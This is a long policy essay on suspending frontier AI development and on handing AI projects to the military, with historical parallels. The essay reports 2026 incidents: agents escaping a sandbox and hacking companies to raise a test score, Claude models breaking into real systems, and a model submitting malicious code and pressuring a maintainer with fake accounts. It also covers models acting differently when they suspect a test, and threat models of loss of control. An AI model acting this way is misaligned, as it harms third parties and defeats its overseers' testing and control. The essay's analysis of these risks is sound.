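A suspension would begin with training runs, which are the easiest part to stop. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they lose little when they interrupt a run. OpenAI stopped training after a security breach in July 2026, and in September it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Officials would need a list of current runs from every developer and cloud company, which they could check against each data centre's electricity use. They would also have to look for jobs that AI agents had started unprompted. Barnett and Scher raise the question of whether officials need several independent ways to shut off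 a data centre in case one fails.

Officials could next lock away or delete the models' weights. Deletion is the only step that nobody can undo, and a forgotten backup could leave it incomplete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which countries delete every copy of one dangerous system. Deletion would make sense for a model that had tried to escape. For most models, locking the weights away seems better, because safety researchers need models to study and the government may later want to restart development. Locked weights are still worth stealing, though, and in 2025 Barnett and Scher judged that AI projects fell far short of the security needed to keep out a foreign state.

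Officials would then account for the chips. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have continuing physical access to data centres and check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many university laboratories and small firms. A government that had taken over the industry would already know where the big data centres were, so most of the effort would go into finding small clusters.

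Staff are harder to manage, because the government can't make them stay. It could pay them to work on safety, which would preserve their tacit knowledge and make a restart possible. Or it could let the teams break up. A restart would then take longer, but some researchers might move abroad and continue their work there. Barnett and Scher mention a useful precedent from the 1990s, when the United States paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work. Generous salaries for safety research would probably achieve more than a ban on working elsewhere.

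Finally, the government would decide which existing services continue. Many people and businesses depend on models that have been on the market for some time, and the risks of those models are fairly well understood. But the same models can help with forbidden research. Barnett and Scher suggest making existing models worse at this, for instance by training them to refuse. Models that a company has used only internally are a better target for suspension, since few outsiders depend on them and nobody has much experience with them in public use.

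### The argument for stopping

The argument for a halt has four premises:

1. Continued development risks a loss of control that nobody could reverse.
2. Present methods cannot show that a more capable system would be safe.
3. A government could stop development for long enough to matter.
4. People would use the time to make AI safer.

The first two explain why someone might want to stop. If either of the others is false, a halt could mean giving up a great deal without reducing the danger.

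### Could people lose control for good?

Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from its weights what it will aim for in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues argue that if a system much more capable than people had aims its developers did not intend, it could prevent them from correcting it, and human extinction would plausibly follow. There might then be no survivors to learn from what went wrong, as there are after most disasters.

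The evidence for its likelihood is mostly opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. AP reports that Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four. These are guesses about something that has never happened, and nobody can check how accurate such guesses tend to be. Still, some of the people making them would profit from saying the risk was small.

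Some sceptics reject the first premise because they doubt that superintelligence would be so powerful. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi quotes, thinks believers in superintelligence wrongly equate it with near-omnipotence. On this view, even a brilliant system would need money, factories and human help, which people could withhold. This doubt is reasonable, but the premise requires only a serious risk, so sceptics would have to be very confident to reject it.

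How serious the risk must be to justify a halt depends on how many lives the halt would lose. OpenAI argues that AI is already speeding up science and helping to find treatments for disease, so some people would die during a halt whom a later model could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would lose roughly 60 million lives. Counting only people alive today, the halt would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point. If better AI could prevent half of all deaths, the halt would have to cut the risk by nearly four points. Anyone who takes a 10 percent risk seriously could accept a halt in either case, provided that it reduced the risk and did not just postpone it.

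### Can developers show that their models are safe?

In 2026 AI models repeatedly broke into computer systems they were not supposed to access. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the company paused training.

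Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between late July and early September. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

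In a July incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute then replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to tell whether they had become safer or better at recognising a test.

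These incidents are good evidence that developers could not predict or contain what their models would do, but much weaker evidence that a model would try to take power. The agents were pursuing tasks people had given them, human mistakes helped let some of them out, and people regained control each time. Someone who thinks AI can be built safely could call these engineering failures and expect better engineering to fix them. Amodei seems to hold a view of this kind, though Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it.

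That reply does not refute the second premise, which is that developers cannot prove their models are safe. A developer may well have built a safe model and still be unable to show it. OpenAI itself says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that continues, developers will know least about the models that could do the most damage. The incidents are also a reason not to rely on a release ban alone. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so a ban on releasing them would not have prevented the escape.

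### Would a halt hold?

A government with the legal authority could stop the large training runs inside its country. These runs need thousands of specialised chips, and OpenAI's two pauses show that a leading developer can stop when it wants to. Keeping them stopped would be expensive. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. The company would owe more than $400 billion for data centres it could no longer use for training, and its shareholders would lobby hard to end the halt. Public opinion might help to sustain it, since 64 percent of Americans in a September poll reported by AP thought AI was developing "too fast", though people who hold that view may still be unwilling to give up AI development.

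Foreign rivals limit how long a national halt can last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

Research on modest hardware could undo a halt more slowly. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would permit more dangerous systems every year. In a discussion that AI Futures Project started about *AI 2040*, one participant expects researchers to find a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on ordinary computers, and wants legal penalties for sharing such findings, like those the United States has long applied to military radar. Another participant replied that about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, taking away the chips would also slow the research,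 and a halt could work without policing what scientists tell each other.

The 90 percent figure is only an estimate, and a government would be unwise to rely on it completely. But policing research has problems too. Inspectors can count chips, but they can only learn about ideas from interviews, whistleblowers and surveillance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how an international body might check that scientists were complying, but leaves open which research to forbid. That would be difficult to decide, because the same experiment can make a model both easier to understand and more capable. The AI Futures Project also objected that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

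### Would the time be well used?

Whether a halt makes anyone safer depends on what researchers do with the extra time. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the amount of relevant safety work matters more than the length of a slowdown. Ten years in which the best researchers left for other jobs might achieve less than two years of well-funded work. So a government that halts development should probably fund safety research in the same law.

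The models of 2026 already break into real systems and behave differently when they suspect a test, and nobody fully understands why. Researchers could usefully spend several years on those problems without any new models. Some people doubt that studying only weaker models would teach researchers much about superintelligence, and they have a point, since new problems may appear only in more capable systems.

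A worse possibility is that the halt ends suddenly and development then moves much faster than before, because developers can use all at once the chips and ideas that accumulated during the halt. People call this an overhang. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates the effect for the AI Futures Project's preferred plan, under which governments pause software progress but companies keep building data centres. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. A hundredfold increase therefore makes it 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or less than a day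 in 2040.

This is a strong objection to a halt that leaves chip factories running. It is weaker if the government also stops new data centres from being built, as Forethought would prefer at first. Some participants in the *AI 2040* discussion would go further and dismantle the chip factories and the machines that equip them. One of them guessed that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate a new deal if the old one failed. AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as its own plan or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips would have a much bigger advantage if everyone else had given theirs up.

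A faster restart might also matter less than Forethought assumes. *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is a major cause of the risk, and suggests that much depends on how well people by then know how to align AI, or give it the aims they intend. A rapid restart might be fairly safe if researchers had solved that problem during the halt, while even a slow one could end badly if they hadn't. But speed would matter a great deal if they had solved only part of the problem and needed time to notice what they had missed, which is the likely case.

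### Two earlier halts

The US government has stopped dangerous research before. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the military to destroy its stocks and confined further research to defence. He extended the order to toxins the following February. The army had destroyed its weapons by 1973, and part of its main laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland became a cancer research centre. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and it took effect in 1975.

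The Soviet Union signed the treaty, which had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its programme. It set up a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up its biological weapons.

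Nixon's order was not fully carried out at home either. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. If one agency could overlook a presidential order about a poison, officials should not assume that they have every copy of a model's weights.

Even so, the American halt has lasted. It was also easy to accept, because the United States had nuclear weapons and its generals saw little use for biological ones. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that AI is different, since it will be extremely useful to armies and businesses before development has to stop.

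The second case was smaller and had a planned end. In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and a dangerous flu virus, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On October 17 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, and asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let 10 go ahead. Officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and an expert board advised them on new rules. The government lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, and replaced it with a special review of the riskiest proposals.

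Officials used the pause to create a new procedure. But the government had paused only its own funding, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue. It also struggled to define what the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus experiments it was funding in Wuhan, China, and critics have disputed that decision ever since. An AI halt would raise similar disputes about which experiments it covers, with far more money at stake.

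### What the developers want instead

The leading developers now say they want to slow down but not stop. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow down, developing new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). By November Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

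Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block unsafe models. Common Dreams reports that he also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and that he says Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The 90-day wait would slow fast development proportionally more than slow development, which is a clever feature. If a company produces a new generation every six months, the wait would stretch that to nine months at most. If AI had cut the cycle to one month, the wait would stretch it to four. But the real delay might be shorter, because staff and older models could keep working on the successor during the wait. And 90 days is very little time to solve a problem that MIRI's researchers think could take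 decades.

OpenAI's proposal is closer to a halt than it first appears. On November 22 Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could monitor AI well enough. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that predicting the next word, or piece of a word, is on average as hard as choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower scores are better. At the end of the month Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold. They wrote in OpenAI's statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

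If developers reached one of these limits and could not show that their safeguards worked, they would have to stop developing more capable models until they could. This halt would be indefinite and would end under much the same condition as the one MIRI wants. OpenAI differs from MIRI mainly in thinking that developers can safely go further before they stop.

Pachocki has not specified the milestone that developers must reach under his proposal, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Any company that thought its rivals were about to cross a voluntary limit would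 also be tempted to cross it. A government that already controlled every developer could remove that temptation within its own borders, but its officials would still have to choose the limit and decide what counts as proof.

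## Handing the project to military personnel

People who talk about the military controlling AI often mean something much weaker than a military transfer, and four arrangements are easy to confuse:

- Military funding: the armed forces pay for research or computing, and the company decides how to do the work.
- Military use: soldiers run a company's model under a contract.
- Military custody: the armed forces hold the weights and command the sites where the models run.
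- Military staffing: members and employees of the armed forces do the research themselves.

Paying for a model or using it leaves its developer in charge, so only custody and staffing count as a transfer.

By late 2026 the US military was using company models widely. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, had 1.5 million daily users in June, up from 80,000 at its launch six months earlier, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to analyse targets and plan strikes in the war against Iran. In a January AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the newest models reach the troops within 30 days of their public release. Under that order, companies would go on making the models. The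 Pentagon also plans to let them train special versions on classified data. Company staff would make these versions, though the military would presumably keep them to itself.

Some new names suggest more change than has happened. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but the office's programmes carried on as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Despite its name, the Super Intelligence Force is a coordinating body rather than a branch of the military, and three of its four leaders run civilian agencies, Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* reported. The fourth is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Asked in September whether the government should own part of the AI companies, he replied "I hope not", according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration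 to reject government stakes*. In a later interview, however, he promised to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that did not cooperate, The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reported.

### Officers in charge, civilians at work

The project has been handed to the military if officers control it, even if civilians do all the technical work. Suppose a general commands a site that holds every American developer's model weights, while 300 civilian researchers, still paid by their old companies, write the code and run the experiments. This is a transfer because the general can start a training run that the chief scientist thinks is unsafe, and can replace a chief scientist who objects. The army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, in roughly this way. It would not be a transfer if soldiers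 only guarded the site while company boards chose what to train, or if twenty military engineers went to work at OpenAI and took instructions from its managers.

The best-known forecast of a government project falls close to the line between handing the project to the military and supervising the companies. In *The Project*, part of Situational Awareness (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the US government would never let a start-up develop superintelligence. He expected the leading developers to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. He allowed that the military might employ these researchers but did not expect it to. He compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and thought the companies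 would return to civilian products once the danger had passed.

Whether Aschenbrenner's venture would be a military transfer depends on whether its managers could refuse an order, which he left open. He noted that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one, so his project would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. He predicted that the project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. No such project had begun by December 2026.

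### How a transfer would work

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the fullest account of the practical problems. It draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers and researchers at the leading developers. Harris and Harris, who founded Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI risks, published the report with many passages redacted.

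Security clearances would probably cause the most trouble. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the research staff at leading American developers were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. Intelligence officers told them that China pressures such people through relatives at home, for instance by threatening a parent's medical care. But the government's ordinary process for Top Secret clearance is slow, and it leaves out useful sources such as commercial data and much public information. Harris and Harris suggest faster private background checks and wider use of a programme that lets US national laboratories hire foreigners. Staff who passed would face continuous monitoring and might have to hand over their phones for review.

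Officials would then have to decide what to classify. Model weights are the obvious candidate, but training methods may be as valuable, and one expert can explain a method to another in ten minutes. If officials classified the methods, security rules would cover ordinary conversations between teams. Researchers would have to work in sealed rooms, preferably far from any city, because spies can pick up speech with lasers and other sensors.

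Copying the weights to a military site would be quick, but keeping them safe there would be difficult. The strictest standard that AI security researchers have proposed requires a completely isolated network, with most communication disabled in the hardware. A former Israeli cyber operative told Harris and Harris that meeting it would be "really hard".

Existing data centres would be hard to secure. Harris and Harris visited one with former special forces operators, who concluded that an attacker could disable the $2 billion facility for at least six months with equipment costing $20,000 to $30,000. A cheap addition to the building would stop the simplest versions of the attack, but many electrical components come from China and could hide a means of sabotage. Several teams had looked into upgrading an existing centre to the necessary standard and tentatively concluded that nobody could do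 it. The armed forces would therefore need new sites, and some of the equipment has waiting lists of several years. Until the sites were ready, they would have to run the project in buildings they considered unsafe or leave the chips idle.

The military would next have to find people, since it has few who can do this work. Hegseth has told the services to use special hiring and pay powers to attract AI talent. The Navy aims to double its number of qualified data and machine-learning engineers, but only by the end of fiscal year 2029. The law does not let the government conscript researchers or forbid them to resign, so a transfer in 2027 would depend mostly on persuading the companies' staff to stay.

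Harris and Harris want several leaders to approve each major decision in the project, including one responsible for keeping the AI under control. Nobody should be able to question a highly persuasive model alone. Overseers should talk to researchers directly, because some companies have used policy staff to filter what officials hear. These rules would have to be in place before the project produced anything powerful, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might be able to resist rules introduced later.

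### Keeping out spies

The argument from espionage assumes that foreign intelligence services will try very hard to steal the weights of a system close to superintelligence, that a private company cannot stop them, and that the armed forces can, or would at least do much better. If so, leaving the weights with a company amounts to giving them to a rival state.

Few people would dispute the first. For the second, Harris and Harris report that all the leading American developers are "almost certainly" penetrated by China. They base this on interviews, including one with a former defence official experienced in catching spies. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and steal them. The researcher said managers knew about the flaws and left them open for months. Most of this testimony is anonymous,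 so outsiders cannot check it, and it is now more than a year and a half old. Even so, companies that grew so quickly are unlikely to be able to keep out China's best spies.

The third premise is weaker because the US government has lost many secrets of its own. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office, including security clearance applications. In 2023 authorities arrested a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard for posting classified documents in an online chat group. The armed forces would probably guard weights better than a company does, but they still may not guard them well enough.

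Even if all three premises are true, they don't require generals to run the research. Harris and Harris recommend that the National Security Agency work directly with every leading developer, and Aschenbrenner mostly asks for help from the intelligence services and physical protection for data centres. A government could impose all of that while the companies kept doing the research. Another former OpenAI researcher guessed, speaking to Harris and Harris, that the companies' security is poor because they expect only mild punishment for it. If so, heavy penalties might improve security a good deal without handing the project to the military.

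### Lawful command

Aschenbrenner's other main argument is that government should control superintelligence because he expects it to be the most powerful military weapon in existence, at least at first. Democracies put their weapons under elected governments, with courts, legislatures and officers who can refuse illegal orders. He thinks a chief executive should not command a superintelligence, just as one should not command a private nuclear arsenal. He adds that the companies' own arrangements for restraining their leaders failed the first time anyone tested them.

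The argument appeals to people with otherwise different views. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. In Fox News' *Pentagon's AI battle will help decide who controls our most powerful military tech*, a Pentagon veteran argues that no private corporation should be able to veto how America defends itself. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, even Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it "might be better" if the government built human-level AI, though he thought this unlikely.

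The comparison with weapons is open to doubt mainly for the models that companies sell today. Gibbons (2026), quoting two other experts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that nuclear arms have no equivalent to releasing a useful, improvable product to the public. That difference would matter little for a system that could disable a country's power grid on request, even if it also had everyday uses such as writing essays.

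A larger problem is that the argument supports government command in general, and a civilian department answers to the same president and Congress as the armed forces do. Harris and Harris asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies who should own a national project and settled on the Department of Energy. So neither of the two works that people most often cite in support of a government takeover proposes that the armed forces run the research.

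Military command could also leave one person in control. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to Gibbons, most Americans are uncomfortable with that, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. Moving control of a superintelligence from a chief executive to a president would be a gain because the president is elected, but one person would still hold the power unless the law also required other people's consent. Harris and Harris also worry that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

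### Experience with dangerous systems

Armed forces have handled nuclear weapons, submarines and explosives for generations. They rehearse emergencies, work in pairs on the most sensitive tasks and punish people who ignore procedure, whereas software companies traditionally release a product and fix it later. Someone who fears losing control of superintelligence might therefore prefer a military project, which would also be free of the commercial race that makes each company afraid to slow down. Aschenbrenner hopes that a government project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety.

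The military's record with nuclear weapons is good but not perfect. In 2007 an Air Force crew mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. Nuclear procedures also rely on knowing how a warhead behaves, which doesn't change from year to year. A new AI model may act in ways nobody has seen before, so its operators would have to write the procedures while still learning what could go wrong.

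The current leadership's attitude is a more immediate concern. Hegseth's January strategy holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off between speed and alignment. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by how fast it adopts new technology rather than how reliable it is.

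Hegseth was writing about deploying existing models, and the department might handle a superintelligence more cautiously, as it does warheads. But a transfer in the near future would give the project to the people who wrote this policy, which tells the military to be less cautious. That makes it hard to argue that military caution would make AI safer.

### What soldiers could not seize

The most common objection to a transfer is that the armed forces would be bad at the work. Harris and Harris found this view even inside the government, where most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed doubted that officials could run such a project from day to day, because frontier AI moves too fast and needs quick decisions about people and money.

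*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, argues that there is no recipe for a leading model. Staff choose the settings for a large training run partly by instinct, after small experiments whose results they may not fully understand. When a run disappoints, people who know the system well have to work out why. Officials could seize the code and the data, but not this judgement. Meta's experience suggests that money alone can't buy it either. The company hired leading researchers from its rivals, with pay packages that reached tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it had still not regained a place among the top American developers.

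Nobody has measured how many people such a project depends on. Jhallard writes in one place of a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, and in another of a last 50 whose judgement nobody can replicate. In jhallard's scenario, even fewer departures start the damage. Three or four important people leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganise. By then, the remaining staff are already working shorter hours, writing more cautiously and taking twice as long to deliver. This is a thought experiment, but it will be familiar to people who have worked under unpopular new management.

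The companies' researchers could leave quickly. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are rich enough never to work again. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened within days to move to Microsoft.

That threat worked because Microsoft was ready to hire them. A transfer that covered every frontier developer in the country would leave no such employer at home. American researchers could then join the military project, do less advanced work, take a job abroad or retire. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would accept remote sites and surveillance, because they regard superintelligence as a calling and could not bear to miss it. But a foreign researcher who resigns while on a common type of work visa has about 60 days to find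 another sponsor or leave the country, so a government that puts pressure on foreign researchers could supply its competitors with the people it most wants to keep.

The project might lose more staff to security clearances than to resignations. Suppose a developer has 200 key researchers, 110 of them born abroad. If half of those 110 fail the security checks or are still waiting for a result, 145 researchers remain. If a quarter of the 145 then refuse to work for the military, the project starts with 109, having lost nearly half of the original group. These proportions are guesses, but the government could reduce the loss from clearances by accepting a greater risk of espionage.

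### How far AI replaces the staff

By late 2026 AI was doing much of the work that departing engineers would have done. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In April, AI was generating 75 percent of Google's new code, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). If models can build better models, officers might need only the weights, the chips and a few people to give instructions.

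Research output has grown less than code output. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, points out in a personal post that other work can become a bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project needs both, then even instant code can only double the number of projects.

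METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80 percent of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that human researchers were still in control and used AI mostly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

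Judgement seems to be the slowest skill to automate, but models are getting better at it. Anthropic showed its models records of research sessions up to the point just before a person took a wrong turn. By April 2026 its Mythos Preview model chose a better next step than the person had 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for a model from November 2025, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. The test used only sessions in which the person had gone wrong, so it doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general.

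As of December 2026, the competence objection still holds against replacing the researchers with soldiers. It is weaker against putting officers in charge of the existing staff, and it may not last. Jhallard expects automation to concentrate decisions in a few executives, whom governments know how to pressure. He suggests that a patient government could wait for researchers to lose their leverage. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that a naive extrapolation puts AI that can design its own successors less than a year away. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months but had little confidence in that finding.

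A government that waited would run a different risk, that the military project would keep making its models more powerful after losing the people best able to warn that they were dangerous. Jhallard expects senior alignment researchers to be among the first to leave. Their work is also harder to automate than coding, because nobody has a reliable test of whether a very capable model is safe. Officers could ask the models to check themselves, but models that might be untrustworthy could give unreliable answers.

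### Secrecy, weapons and civilian services

A classified project would also be harder to criticise. In 2026 outsiders could examine Anthropic's data and publish what they found, and more than a thousand employees of the leading developers could sign an open letter about the pace of their work. A researcher on a military project who revealed a safety problem might go to prison. Aschenbrenner proposes involving Congress and having the Senate confirm the project's leaders. Harris and Harris propose legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems. They also found that the companies are hardly open, and that some forbid technical staff to speak to officials. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. With good oversight by Congress, legislators might learn more than they do from the companies now, but the public would learn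 much less, and scientists outside the project could not check its claims about safety.

Military aims would probably turn research towards weapons. Hegseth's strategy names seven leading projects, including AI for planning battles, a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI, and a scheme to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Defenders of a transfer can reply that companies already sell to the armed forces and that rival states will build such weapons anyway. Aschenbrenner wants the first uses to be defensive. Military use could conflict with safety, because a good weapon may need freedoms that a safe model should not have. Harris and Harris, who want offensive operations built into a national project from the start, mention that its leaders might loosen a model's containment to let it support cyberattacks.

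The last difficulty is civilian services, because a model on an isolated military network cannot also serve the public. Losing customers would also hurt the project, because their use of a model produces data for training the next one and their payments attract the investors who finance the chips. In 2025 Harris and Harris put the big cloud companies' annual spending on infrastructure at about $300 billion, nearly a fifth of what Congress allocates each year outside programmes such as Social Security. They doubted that the government could pay for everything and suggested selling whatever models it could release safely and giving the original investors a share of the profits.

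Aschenbrenner points out that military technology has often reached civilians later. Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. But airlines kept their existing planes while they waited, whereas the AI companies' customers could lose the models they already use if the military took over every model. A government could avoid that by leaving older models with the companies and moving only the most capable systems to the military. The companies would then keep their customers, but also many of the engineers the military project needed.

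## Military or civilian custody: the case of atomic energy

The United States has already decided once whether the military or civilians should run a powerful technology that the government owned outright. At the end of the Second World War, it was the only country with atomic bombs, and the army controlled every plant that made them. Congress put civilians in charge in 1946. Over the next twenty years, the armed forces gradually gained custody of the bombs, while civilians continued to design and build them.

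### An army project with civilian workers

General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took command of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. He chose the sites and contractors, controlled the money and decided which scientists could know what. Most of the people who did the work were civilians employed by contractors. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory under contract, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as director. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Other firms ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

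Groves had wanted to make the Los Alamos scientists army officers. Oppenheimer was willing, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher argued that good research would be impossible under military discipline. When Bacher agreed to join, he wrote that his letter of acceptance was also his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became military. The army never carried out the plan. A peacetime government would probably find it even harder to bring AI researchers into the military, since Groves failed with physicists who badly wanted to win a war.

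### Two bills

Before the war ended, a government panel called the Interim Committee began drafting a law for the peacetime programme. An early version gave two army and two navy officers seats on a part-time commission of nine, according to Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting*. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had organised much of the country's wartime science, wanted only civilians on it. General Kenneth Royall replied that the subject was mostly military and that Congress would act faster if the commission reflected this.

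The draft became the May-Johnson bill of October 1945. The commission would have controlled all forms of atomic energy, but the bill let serving officers sit on its board and fill the two full-time posts at the top of its staff. The army could therefore have kept running the programme through a formally separate body. Critics called May-Johnson a military bill, but Wellerstein says in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) that this is not entirely true.

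Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found the bill acceptable, but many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge did not, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The objectors wanted to share their findings freely again now that the war was over. Under the bill, people who broke its secrecy rules faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and many physicists thought it endangered their whole discipline, according to Garisto's *December 1945*. Some even talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown, Time's *The Atomic Age* reported. Groves helped the objectors' case by refusing to give Congress classified information about the bomb, according to the Arms Control Association.

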